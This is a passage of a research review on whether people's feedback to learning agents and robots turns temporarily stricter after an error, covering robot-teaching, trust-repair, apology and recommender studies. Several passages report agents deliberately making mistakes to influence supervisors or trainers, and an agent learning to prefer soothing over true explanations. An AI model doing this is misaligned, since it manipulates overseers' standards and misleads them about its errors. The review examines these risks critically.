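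One group of 32 people had to choose between rating the robot good or bad and giving it an instruction, such as moving left or closing the gripper. They marked shorter stretches of video when the robot had made an error, and the stretches tended to be shorter for errors they thought were worse (a rank correlation of −0.29). They also spent more time on errors and gave instructions more often, whereas they tended to give ratings after successes.

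The other group, of 30 people, wrote comments in their own words. Their comments were longer when the robot had made an error, but the other effects were weaker. There was modest evidence that they marked shorter stretches for errors (p = 0.043), with no significant link to severity, and they spent no more time on errors than on successes. Some of them also suggested improvements to the successful videos, including one participant who would have started with the tomatoes.

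All of this feedback is about the error itself, so it does not show carry-over. For example, a detailed correction of a spilled onion does not show whether the same person would have been harsher about the lettuce. Huang and colleagues varied the order of the videos, so some people judged a correct salad step straight after a mistake and others did not. Comparing their judgments could help test for carry-over, but the published analysis groups the answers by video and does not make this comparison.

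The study shows that errors change the kind of feedback a system receives. The error with the dishwasher pods drew more bare "bad" ratings than the other errors did, even though participants considered it the worst. One participant explained that the robot lacked a concept, which is hard to teach with a series of movements. A system that took instructions to mean serious concern and bare ratings to mean mild concern would misread such a person. It could also easily misread encouragement, such as the "you'll get it next time" that one participant wrote when the robot failed to pick up the tomatoes.

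Past performance also seems to affect how people teach. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that a robot's recent performance, its overall progress and people's trust in it affect whether they instruct it or evaluate it. Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* quotes a study in which children taught a robot more actively if it made mistakes than if it made none. People who teach more after an error may not be teaching more strictly, and a log that records only the amount of feedback would not show the difference.

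### Why an unreliable agent can get gentler feedback

In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people rated the same step higher if the dog had behaved badly before. Such feedback is called policy-dependent because it depends on how the agent usually behaves as well as on what it has just done. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the finding and treats human trainers as the clearest example of a training signal that shifts as agent and trainer interact.

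The advantage formula explains why a trainer might do this deliberately. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the dog nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one is an improvement and earns about +1. Once the dog has learned the best action, the middle one earns about −1, even though the trainer's aim has not changed. As the dog adopts the best action, that action's advantage over its usual behaviour shrinks towards zero, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it. A system that treated each rating as the action's fixed value would lower its estimate of that value as the praise declined, and might unlearn the action.

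Participants' ratings did not match the formula exactly. The formula predicts a neutral rating when a dog repeats its usual acceptable step, but participants rated that step well below zero, on a scale whose lower end included scolding and a mild electric shock. It also predicts lower ratings after good behaviour than after acceptable behaviour, but the experiment found no reliable difference between those two groups. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance, so participants may have been marking it down for ignoring their training.

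MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as an estimate of advantage. After each action it changes the settings θ of the agent's policy by

Δθ = η f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback, η is the learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇ is the direction to move the settings to make the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and dividing by the action's probability compensates for common actions getting feedback more often.

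A user's general annoyance after an error would do little lasting harm to an agent that learns by this formula. Suppose the user marks every action in a situation down by the same amount c. On average, this changes the update by −ηc times the sum of ∇π(s, a) over all the actions. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the agent learns the same thing on average as it would from a calm user. Strictness towards one action, such as sending email, would still distort what the agent learns. So would responding only to disliked actions, because the cancellation requires feedback on every action the agent takes.

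*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that people were lenient towards unreliable robots in a more practical task. Each of the 60 participants supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could take hold of the arm at any time to guide it. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25 percent of attempts for half the participants and 75 percent for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them money, but its movements followed a fixed plan.

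The researchers expected people to distrust the unreliable robot and correct it needlessly, but the opposite happened. The table shows the average rates, with approximate counts per participant calculated from the number of attempts.

| Participants' behaviour | Robot with 25% success | Robot with 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| Left a failure uncorrected | 11.3% (5 of 48) | 2.8% (0.4 of 16) |
| Corrected an attempt that would have succeeded | 2.0% (0.3 of 16) | 9.8% (5 of 48) |
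| Share of the path remaining at the first correction, direct movements | 4.6% | 14.2% |

People stepped in earlier with the better robot and corrected it more often when it needed no help. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants held the competent robot to a high standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. Growing fatigue would produce the reverse, so it seems a less likely explanation, even though guiding an arm 43 times is more tiring than guiding it 20 times.

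Wang and colleagues advise caution in treating the lack of a correction as approval when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1 percent of uncorrected attempts were failures with the competent robot, against 4.1 percent with the unreliable one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rates in the table, which imply about 1 percent for the competent robot and 26 percent for the unreliable one. Based on the table's rates, the lack of a correction is much weaker evidence of approval when an agent fails often.

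This experiment seems to conflict with the driving study, where seeing a crash made people more cautious. The difference may be whether people can wait and still prevent the failure. A person with a hand near the robot arm can watch until the last moment and still stop it. Once a car has pulled out to overtake or an email has been sent, it is too late. If this explanation is right, seeing an error should make users stricter about actions that can't be undone and more tolerant of work they can inspect first. None of these experiments tested both kinds of judgement in the same people.

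Wang and colleagues suggest that designers consider having a competent robot occasionally make low-stakes mistakes on purpose, so that people make fewer needless corrections. An agent that did this would influence its supervisor's standards, and the supervisor might then miss an important mistake.

### A Tetris player that misbehaved

A 2012 experiment comes closer to the fourth link, the effect on the trained agent. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students teach a program to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing each piece it placed. The program learned to predict these judgements and normally chose the placement with the highest predicted reward.

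For one group of students, it always did so. For a second group, it made worse moves whenever the student's feedback became less frequent, which the researchers expected would bring the student's attention back. They paired each student in a third group with one in the second, and the program made bad moves on the schedule set by that other student. They could then separate the effect of bad moves in general from that of bad moves that respond to the trainer.

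Misbehaviour did not significantly change how often students gave feedback, but it did make the programs worse players. The researchers tested what each program had learned by having it always choose the move it predicted to be best, so the deliberate bad moves did not count against it. Programs from both misbehaving groups still cleared fewer lines than those that had not misbehaved (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024).

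Among students who trained a successful player, those whose program responded to their attention gave somewhat more feedback, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), with 10 students in one group and 16 in the other. The paper's conclusion that misbehaviour increases feedback depends on this subset. Selecting students by how well their training turned out can itself create a difference between the groups, so the full-sample result deserves more weight.

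Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker players. The students may have become frustrated and given worse feedback, which is the kind of harm this report examines. Or the feedback may have been just as accurate but less useful, because it taught the program to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones when it needed to tell good moves from the best. To decide between these explanations, the researchers proposed relabeling every recorded move with one fixed scoring rule and training the programs again. If the gap remained, the choice of moves would be responsible. They had not yet run that test, so the result shows that an agent's mistakes can spoil its training, but not that people's reactions are to blame.

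In a companion experiment, Knox and colleagues told some students that they were teaching the program and others that they were commenting on a recording of it. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the programs trained on their feedback played equally well. These results are mildly reassuring about studies that use recorded videos.

### How long the change lasts

Identifying a transient reaction requires feedback from the same person at several times, to see whether the reaction fades. The driving study collected all its answers in one survey shortly after the video, and Elfie's planners took about 25 minutes to finish the whole experiment. On the icy maps, their feedback was slightly more cautious in the first game than in the third, by 0.17 standard deviations, but the grassy maps showed no such trend. The trend on ice also averages people who had read the warning with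 people who had read the reassurance, so it may reflect practice more than fading alarm.

In the robot-arm experiment, the leniency towards the unreliable robot lasted beyond the early attempts. The differences in missed and unnecessary corrections remained when Wang and colleagues excluded the first 32 of the 64 attempts. But this robot kept failing, so its supervisors had no reason to raise their expectations, unlike the user of an agent that makes one serious mistake and then works well for a month.

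In studies of people's spontaneous reactions to a series of errors, one group reacted less over time and another grew more frustrated. In *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), people usually reacted more strongly to a robot's first mistake than to its last. One participant laughed and leaned towards the robot at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Children in *Calling for Backup* (2026) became less patient when a robot repeatedly failed to understand them. They were mostly confused after the first failure, many stopped answering or looked around for the researcher after the second, and they were most frustrated by the third. The adults may have got used to the errors because they could fix each one themselves, whereas the children had no way to make the robot understand them.

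Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, observed people over a longer period by leaving a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup. Of the 49 people who used it, seven came back at least once. People reacted to errors and sometimes to the absence of an error, which suggests that earlier failures had changed what they expected. They also reacted to their phones and to each other, so a system that learned from faces and remarks would have to identify which reactions were to the robot. The seven who returned are probably not typical, since anyone put off by a mistake could buy coffee elsewhere. The reactions were not training feedback, because the robot was not learning from them.

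No published study appears to have followed people's feedback to a learning agent for days or weeks after an error. The third link, that stricter feedback fades while what the user wants stays the same, therefore has no direct experimental support from people training an agent. These experiments also don't show that such reactions last.

The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could give people an agent to use for a few weeks and have it make a harmless but convincing mistake for a randomly chosen half of them. Everyone would judge the same set of unrelated actions a day before the mistake, an hour after it and a week after it. Comparing the two halves would separate the mistake's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Asking each time how reliable the agent seems would help distinguish people who had regained confidence in its abilities from those who had only calmed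 down. If the effect were as large as the gap in the driving study, about 50 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect that had faded to half that size would take about 200 per group.

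## Trust experiments: how fast trust returns and what repair does

Researchers have measured people's trust in machines since the early 1990s, sometimes after every trial, but experiments have not tracked users' feedback to a learning agent for weeks after an error. Trust here means a user's willingness to rely on an agent, which experimenters measure by asking for a rating or observing how much work the user delegates. A trust rating is closer to a belief about the agent's capability than to a preference, since a user can trust the agent less to send emails but still want the same emails sent. Trust experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about whether stricter feedback after an error fades.

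### A pump that failed twice

In a classic 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, report that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

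Lee and Moray then built a time-series model of the ratings. In the model, trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, on the plant's output and on whether a fault occurred. In simplified form:

T_t = c + φT_(t−1) + aP_t − bF_t

T_t is trust after trial t, P_t is the output, and F_t is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. φ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much trust carries over from the previous trial. The weights on output and faults are a and b, and c is a constant.

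The carry-over spreads the effect of a single fault across later trials. Suppose φ is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. Compared with a run without faults, trust is 2 points lower right after the fault, then 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points lower over the next three trials, even though the pump works perfectly again. If φ is 0.9, trust is still 0.7 points lower ten trials later. A fault that also reduces the output lowers trust further, because it lowers P_t as well. If the fault continues, each trial adds a new loss to what remains of the old ones, and with φ at 0.6 the total shortfall grows towards 5 points. Lee likewise found, in the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

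In this equation a fault lowers trust by the same b points however long the good record before it, whereas in the Bayesian benchmark for overcorrection a long good record softens the effect of a failure. The equation also assumes that trust recovers, because any value of φ below 1 makes the effect of a fault shrink towards zero once the plant runs normally. So a close fit over 50 trials would be weak evidence that trust returns all the way.

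### Trust matters in comparison with the alternative

Lee's dissertation then examined how trust affects what people do. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence, meaning their belief that they could run the plant by hand. A time-series model that combined the two ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. Trust explains only part of that figure, since the biases capture a person's standing inclination to use or avoid automation. A further experiment reproduced the result with different faults and found that the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

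Yang and colleagues sum up the later research in a rule: people use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and take over when it doesn't. This explains why the same loss of trust can produce different feedback. Suppose two users' trust in an email agent falls from 8 to 6 out of 10. One rates their ability to handle the mail at 7 and starts refusing the agent's requests. The other, who is answering customers in a language they barely speak, rates their ability at 4 and keeps approving. A system that learned from approvals would conclude that only the first user's wishes had changed, when neither user's had.

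Trust also seems to affect delegation less when the partner is a person. *The dynamics of trust* found this in two simulated process-control experiments, although trust affected task allocation in the same way for human and automated partners. This complicates the test of asking whether a user who won't let an agent send an email would let a human assistant send it. The user might let the assistant send it even after losing as much trust in the assistant as in the agent.

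In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. Closer checking can raise the number of rejections without any change in standards. If one in ten of an agent's drafts contains a real mistake, a user who reads half of them will reject about 5 percent of all drafts. After an error, the same user may read every draft and reject 10 percent. A learning system should keep the extra rejections, because they reflect better information about the drafts rather than stricter standards.

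### Why a failure moves trust more than a success

Yang and colleagues tested how an automated aid's successes and failures affect trust, using many more failures than Lee and Moray had. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they chose between a picture they had seen and a new one. In each trial they first answered from memory, then saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. After every trial they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

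| Aid's recommendation | Person's first answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust by about three times as much as a success raised it. A rational learner would show the same pattern, so the difference alone isn't evidence of overcorrection. Someone who thinks the aid is right 80 percent of the time already expects it to succeed, so they learn less from a success than from a failure. Under the Beta model from the benchmark, the ratio between the two changes is p / (1 − p), where p is the expected success rate. That is 4 to 1 at 80 percent, and 19 to 1 for the email user who expects 95 percent. A ratio of 3 to 1 isn't excessive by this standard.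 However, a rational learner's ratio should also rise with the aid's reliability, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes.

The effect of the final outcome on trust is better evidence of a bias. In the fourth and sixth rows of the table, the person's first answer was right and the aid was wrong. Trust fell by 3.7 points if the person ignored the advice, and by 5.0 if they followed it and got the trial wrong (p = 0.01 for the difference). The aid was equally wrong in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. But they couldn't assign people to follow the bad advice. People may have followed it in trials where they already trusted the aid more, so their trust had more room to fall.

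If the bias is real, luck will affect the feedback users give after an error. Suppose an email agent picks the wrong recipient twice, and the user catches one draft before it is sent but misses the other. Both mistakes are equally good evidence about how the agent handles addresses, but the sent email would probably make the user stricter. Some of the extra strictness could be justified, because seeing a leak may teach the user how harmful leaks are. Participants in the picture task had little to learn about the harm of errors, because a wrong answer could only reduce a bonus of a few dollars.

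Average trust ended at 56.6 for the least reliable aid, 73.8 for the middle one and 81.6 for the best, so people learned roughly how good their aid was. Laboratory participants finished all 40 trials in about nine minutes, with about 13 seconds between ratings, which is far too short to show whether someone calms down overnight.

### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Trust repair is an action meant to restore trust after an error. Researchers usually compare four kinds. After misdirecting the confidential message, an email agent could offer the user:

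- an apology, which accepts blame and expresses regret
- an explanation, for example that two contacts have the same surname
- a promise, for example to show the full address before sending from now on
- a denial, for example that the agent used the correct entry and someone else had edited the address book

An explanation can change what the user believes the agent can do, since an agent that confuses surnames may still be safe to use with unusual names. A denial also concerns the cause, but blames something other than the agent. An apology gives the user almost no information about how the agent will handle the next email and should mainly affect anger. A promise is a claim about the future that the user can later check.

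In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) say the evidence is mixed on which kind of trust repair works best. They cite experiments in which an apology helped when people blamed a robot's error on a lack of competence. In a navigation task by Bai and Chen, explanations that blamed outside circumstances repaired trust best, and those that admitted a failure of integrity repaired it least. An agent that learns from users' reactions could therefore learn to prefer soothing explanations over true ones, and so influence its own training data.

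*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a repair message but no comparison group. Thirty university students built a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot, which fetched bricks in one task and counted the remaining stock in the other. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face while apologising and asking for a second chance. Participants rated their trust at every stage.

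Webb and colleagues did include a comparison. In their computer game, 38 people put out fires with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was leading someone out of the building, which players couldn't see. Nineteen players got only the message "I'm busy." The other 19 learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for both groups.

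| What happened | Before | Just after | Final rating or after apology | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed delivery, then apology (0–100) | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Failed count, then apology (0–100) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |
| Refusal with an explanation (1–10) | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |
| Refusal without an explanation (1–10) | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |

Every participant in the brick experiment received the apology, so its effect can't be separated from the passage of time or from people reconsidering their answers when asked the same questions again. Renewed good performance can't explain the recovery, because the robot did no further work between the failure and the apology. In the game, about half of the lost trust returned without any explanation as the robot went on helping, so only the final difference between the two groups, 7.89 against 6.21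 (p = 0.026), can be attributed to the explanation.

The result from the game also calls for caution. The robot had made no mistake, and telling players so corrected a false belief about its motives, which is easier than persuading someone to overlook a real error. Saying "I'm busy" may have offended people more than silence would have. Results also differed on a longer trust questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Average scores fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it, a difference too small to support much of a benefit. Webb and colleagues stress that only the fall without an explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.047, against 0.090 with one), but two nearly equal falls can easily land on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

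Answers to individual questions in the brick experiment suggest that the apology restored people's liking for dealing with the robot more than their confidence in its abilities. After the failed delivery, agreement that the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. The apology brought scores for warmth and communication back to the high 70s, but scores for competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. A user's overall rating could therefore recover after an apology while their willingness to approve a risky action stayed low.

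A second failure affected willingness to delegate more than it affected trust ratings. After one failure, 90 percent of participants (27 people) would have given the robot another similar task, but after two failures only 63 percent (19 people) would. Average trust at the end of the two tasks differed by just four points, at 65.2 and 61.0. A yes-or-no decision has a threshold, so a small further loss of trust can push many people below it. Some participants who gave up on the robot said that two errors in two simple tasks were too many, which is a reasonable conclusion.

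### Late Uber rides

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) tested repair on people's spending rather than on laboratory ratings, which cost participants nothing. The experiment included 1.5 million customers of the ride-hailing company Uber. Customers entered it when a trip took much longer than the app had estimated, typically by 10 to 15 minutes or more. An hour later, most groups received an email. The researchers randomly varied whether it contained an apology, what kind, and whether it came with a 5-dollar coupon. A control group received nothing. The researchers then tracked everyone's use of Uber for 84 days.

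The table shows approximate differences from the control group in the number of rides.

| Email after the late trip | First 7 days | First 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon only | +1.0% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.1% | +0.7% |
| Apology with a promise, and coupon | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| Basic apology only | +0.4% | −0.6% |
| Apology with a promise only | −0.1% | −1.1% |

The standard errors are 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for the first week and 0.3 to 0.5 for the full period, so differences smaller than about twice the standard error could easily be chance. Given this uncertainty, the coupon led to slightly more rides, but words alone did not. Over 84 days, customers who received a promise without a coupon took slightly fewer rides than customers who heard nothing. Halperin and colleagues cite a similar experiment by the ride company Via, in which an apology without a coupon also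 had no significant effect.

Only about 30 percent of customers opened these emails, so the effect on people who read them may have been larger, though it would still be modest compared with the original damage. In a separate analysis, Halperin and colleagues matched customers who had a very late trip with similar customers whose trip was on time, and estimated that the late trip reduced later spending by 5 to 10 percent. That estimate is less certain than the email results because the matching could have missed differences between the two groups.

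This design separates the effect of repair from the effect of time better than either robot study. Everyone, including the control group, had a late ride, and the same number of days passed for everyone, so the emails explain the differences between groups. But the experiment had no group without a late ride for comparison, so it can't show how quickly trust returns by itself.

Halperin and colleagues explain the results with a model in which customers don't know whether a company is good or bad. A late trip might mean a bad company or just heavy traffic. Customers update their belief about the company and leave if they expect better quality from an alternative, much as Lee's operators compared the automation with themselves. An apology improves that belief only if apologizing costs a good company less than a bad one, or benefits a good company more. If apologies are free, every company makes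 them, so they carry no information. By this reasoning, users should learn nothing from an AI agent's apology, because the agent can produce unlimited apologies at almost no cost.

Ratings may be easier to influence than spending. Halperin and colleagues discuss an experiment on an auction website in which a bare apology improved customers' ratings of a seller more than an offer of money did. One of their explanations is that customers give up very little by changing a rating. Another is that the money may have felt like a bribe, since customers received it only if they changed the rating. The first explanation would matter for preference learning, because users also give up very little by changing a thumbs-up or star rating. An agent's apology might then improve its ratings without making anyone more willing to rely on it.

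### Repeated errors

For some customers with a second or third late trip, Halperin and colleagues also randomised whether Uber apologised again. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference over the following week. A third reduced spending, compared with customers who had three late trips but only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues suggest that an apology works as an implicit promise to do better, so the next failure disappoints customers more.

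Other research also finds that repair becomes harder after several failures. Webb and colleagues report that Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that repeatedly violated people's trust, and no strategy restored trust to its original level. They add that the violations may have been too close together for any strategy to work. *Double jeopardy*, a paper on online complaints about companies, suggests that a conciliatory reply makes committed customers more forgiving than others only if the brand hasn't failed them before.

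The equation from the pasteurisation plant doesn't capture this, because it adds up the effects of successive faults without counting each new fault as worse than the last. A model of user feedback would need an extra term if a second error also changes how people interpret the first. For example, a user may dismiss one misdirected message as a fluke, then decide after another that neither was.

### When anger fades but avoidance grows

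Research on customers suggests that at least two reactions can follow a failure and change in opposite directions, whereas this section has so far treated trust as a single number that falls and then partly recovers. In *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies*, Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux (2014) summarise their 2009 study of people who had complained publicly online about a company. Over time, the complainers' desire for revenge decreased, but their desire to avoid the company increased.

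An agent's user could react in the same two ways. The wish to punish might show up as low ratings and angry comments, and avoidance as refusals, new prohibitions or not using the agent. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that the wish to punish falls steadily from 6 to 2 over a month while avoidance rises steadily from 2 to 6. A measure that adds the two would stay at 8 and look like a stable preference. A system that assumed all strictness after an error fades as the low ratings do would wrongly expect the refusals to fade too.

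The same research found that desire for revenge fell more slowly, and avoidance grew faster, among customers who had a strong relationship with the company than among those with a weaker one. This is the opposite of what the Bayesian benchmark predicts for a user with a long record of good experiences. A strong relationship isn't the same as a long record, but the finding suggests that some of the reaction comes from a sense of betrayal, which beliefs about capability don't explain. In a follow-up experiment, Grégoire and colleagues found that these customers responded better to an apology and compensation.

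Later work suggests that anger may not fade by itself. Grégoire, Khamitov and colleagues (2024), in *The attenuation effects of time and “sensemaking” surveys on customer revenge*, ran four experiments lasting four to eight weeks. Customers who completed three or four surveys encouraging them to reflect on a serious service failure reported less desire for revenge than a control group that completed only one. Academy of Marketing Science's *How to Reduce Customer Anger After a Service Failure* reports that in several of the studies, customers whom researchers left alone did not become meaningfully less angry, and some wanted revenge more as time passed.

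The surveys may therefore have caused part of the recovery that earlier longitudinal studies attributed to time. Trust experiments face a similar problem, because rating a robot after every trial makes participants repeatedly think about its performance. The effect is probably smaller, since a two-second slider is a much weaker prompt than a page of questions about what felt unfair. Even so, an experiment that tracks people's feedback after an error should include a second group that gives feedback only at the end, to help test whether the repeated questions contributed to any recovery.

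Avoidance doesn't always grow either. *How Customer Avoidance Leads to Customers Returning* (2025) followed 906 customers of online travel agencies in China who had complained and received a coupon. On a 7-point scale, their desire to avoid the agency averaged 5.02 after a week, 5.11 after three months and 4.76 after six months. Every customer in the study was compensated, so the coupon may explain why the result differs from the earlier finding. The study also lost more than a quarter of its respondents, and the customers who most wanted to avoid the agency may have been the most likely to drop out.

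The measures in this study changed in different ways. Between the first survey and the second, the intention to use the agency again rose from 4.86 to 5.48, while the desire to avoid it hardly changed. By six months avoidance had fallen, but the intention to speak badly of the agency had risen slightly, from 5.34 to 5.48. People can apparently return to a service while still resenting it. Similarly, an agent's user might resume approving its requests but still rate its work harshly.

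### From a trust curve to preference labels

Even a complete recovery curve would not show when a learning system should start treating a user's refusals as reliable evidence of their preferences again. The pasteurisation model measures recovery in trials, while a system that discounts old feedback might measure its age in days. With φ at 0.6, more than 90 percent of a fault's effect disappears within five uneventful trials. Those trials take half a day for a user who receives ten requests a day and five weeks for a user who receives one a week, and they do not happen for a user who has stopped delegating.

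A fall in trust affects some kinds of feedback much more than others. In the earlier calculation, a fall in believed accuracy from 95 to 77 percent reduced approvals of email from 70 to 10 percent. Suppose the same user chooses between two drafts, knowing that the agent will send whichever one they pick. One draft is worth 1 point more if it reaches the right person, and both do the same damage if they reach the wrong one. The same fall in trust lowers the chance of choosing the better draft only from 83 to 79 percent, because the risk of a wrong address applies to both. Trust curves are therefore much more relevant to approvals, and to comparisons between a cautious action and a risky one, than to comparisons of style or wording.

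Trust ratings are most useful alongside the feedback itself, since the combination rules out some explanations that neither could rule out alone.

| Trust some time after the error | Approvals at that time | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | Recovered | The user's doubts or anger have passed |
| Recovered | Still low | The user's priorities have changed, or avoidance has become a habit |
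| Still low | Recovered | The user has no better alternative, or approves without reading |
| Still low | Still low | The user still considers the agent unreliable, and their wishes may or may not have changed |

The second row is the most informative for preference learning, because lasting doubt about the agent's ability can no longer explain the refusals. None of the trust experiments also measured preferences over a range of actions, so they can't show how common each combination is.

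The average rating across users can also rise after an error even if no individual's trust has recovered. Suppose that after an error 60 users rate an agent's work 4 out of 5 and 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If 30 of the 40 unhappy users stop using the agent, the average among the remaining users rises to 3.7, even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer who saw only that average might conclude that the reaction had passed and discard the early low ratings, which were the only feedback the departed users left.

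## Recommender systems: temporary shifts in ratings and negative feedback

Recommender systems choose which films, songs, videos or products to show each person. Unlike the trust experiments, they collect dated feedback from the same people over months or years. If someone becomes stricter for a day and then returns to normal, these records should show the change, but they usually don't show its cause because they don't mark when a recommendation went badly wrong.

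### What a recommender records

Recommender systems receive some explicit feedback, such as star ratings, dislikes and presses of a "not interested" button, but most of their feedback is implicit and comes from clicks, skips, purchases and watch time. The most widely used approach to recommendation, collaborative filtering, predicts what one person will like from patterns in the behaviour of many others.

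Implicit feedback is easy to misread. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that most systems log a click on a video as a success, even if the person soon finds it isn't what they wanted. They call it "tolerance" when someone continues with an item after losing interest in it. In their survey of users of a Chinese site for software developers, 90 percent agreed that clicking on a product and then doing nothing more means the person isn't really interested.

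In a recommender system, a bad recommendation is the equivalent of an agent's mistake. When someone dislikes a badly recommended video, the dislike is feedback on the error. Post-error feedback is how they respond to later videos, for example by skipping one they would normally have watched. Most research on negative feedback is about the dislike itself, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a bad recommendation makes people harsher about later ones.

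### Separating a bad day from a change of taste

*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) presents the best-known method for finding temporary shifts in ratings. Koren used more than 100 million dated ratings, from one to five stars, that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between 1999 and 2005.

The simplest prediction of a rating adds the average of all ratings (μ), the user's usual deviation from that average (b_u) and the film's usual deviation from it (b_i). In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, Joe tends to rate 0.3 lower than other people, and *Titanic* scores 0.5 higher than other films. The prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

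Koren then let the user's part change over time:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t

The first term is the user's stable level. The second is a slow trend. Its direction and speed are set by α_u, and dev_u(t) grows with the distance between day t and the average date of the user's ratings. Koren raised that distance to the power 0.4, so the trend flattens out, with dev rising from 6.3 at 100 days to only 15.8 at 1,000. The third term, b_u,t, applies only to day t. The system finds all these values together by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty that pulls each term towards zero unless the ratings support it.

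Suppose Joe has rated 40 films by his usual standard and then, one evening, rates ten more films 0.8 stars lower than he normally would. A model without a day term lowers its estimate of his level from −0.3 to −0.46, and its prediction for *Titanic* drops from 3.9 to 3.74. Recency weighting, which gives newer feedback more influence, lowers the prediction further, to 3.5 if each new rating counts four times as much as an old one. A model with a day term can assign the −0.8 to that evening and still predict 3.9 for the following week.

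Koren measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap in stars between predicted and actual ratings, with large errors counting more. The table shows how RMSE fell as the model allowed for more kinds of change.

| What the model includes | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Fixed levels for users and films | 0.9799 |
| Also changes in each film's popularity | 0.9771 |
| Also a slow trend for each user | 0.9731 |
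| Also a term for each user on each day | 0.9605 |
| Also changes in how widely each user spreads their ratings | 0.9555 |

The day term reduced the error by 0.0126, or 1.3 percent, about three times as much as the slow trend did. A more flexible trend helped a little without the day term (0.9714) but made almost no difference with it (0.9603). Even Netflix's own commercial system, which also used people's individual tastes, had an only slightly lower error of 0.9514 on the same test.

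The test ratings came later than the training ratings. The model has no day term for a user on a day that isn't in that user's training data, so fitting day terms can improve predictions for that day only by improving the estimates of the other terms. If some test ratings fell on the same day as a user's last training ratings, the day term would also have helped directly. Koren's results don't separate the two effects.

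Koren noticed that the ratings a person gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value, and lists three possible reasons: the person's mood, the influence of the ratings on each other, and a different member of the household using the account. Bad recommendations are not on the list. They could contribute to the person's mood, but the data contain no record of errors. The result shows that short-lived shifts in feedback are common enough to affect predictions, but it doesn't show that mistakes cause them.

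Estimating a day term also requires several ratings from the same day. If Joe rates only one film one evening, and rates it a star too low, the model can't separate the effect of a bad mood from his dislike of the film. Ten low ratings that evening, including some for films of a kind he loves, are much easier to attribute to his mood. Netflix customers rated films on 40 different days on average, so the model had to estimate about 40 day terms per customer.

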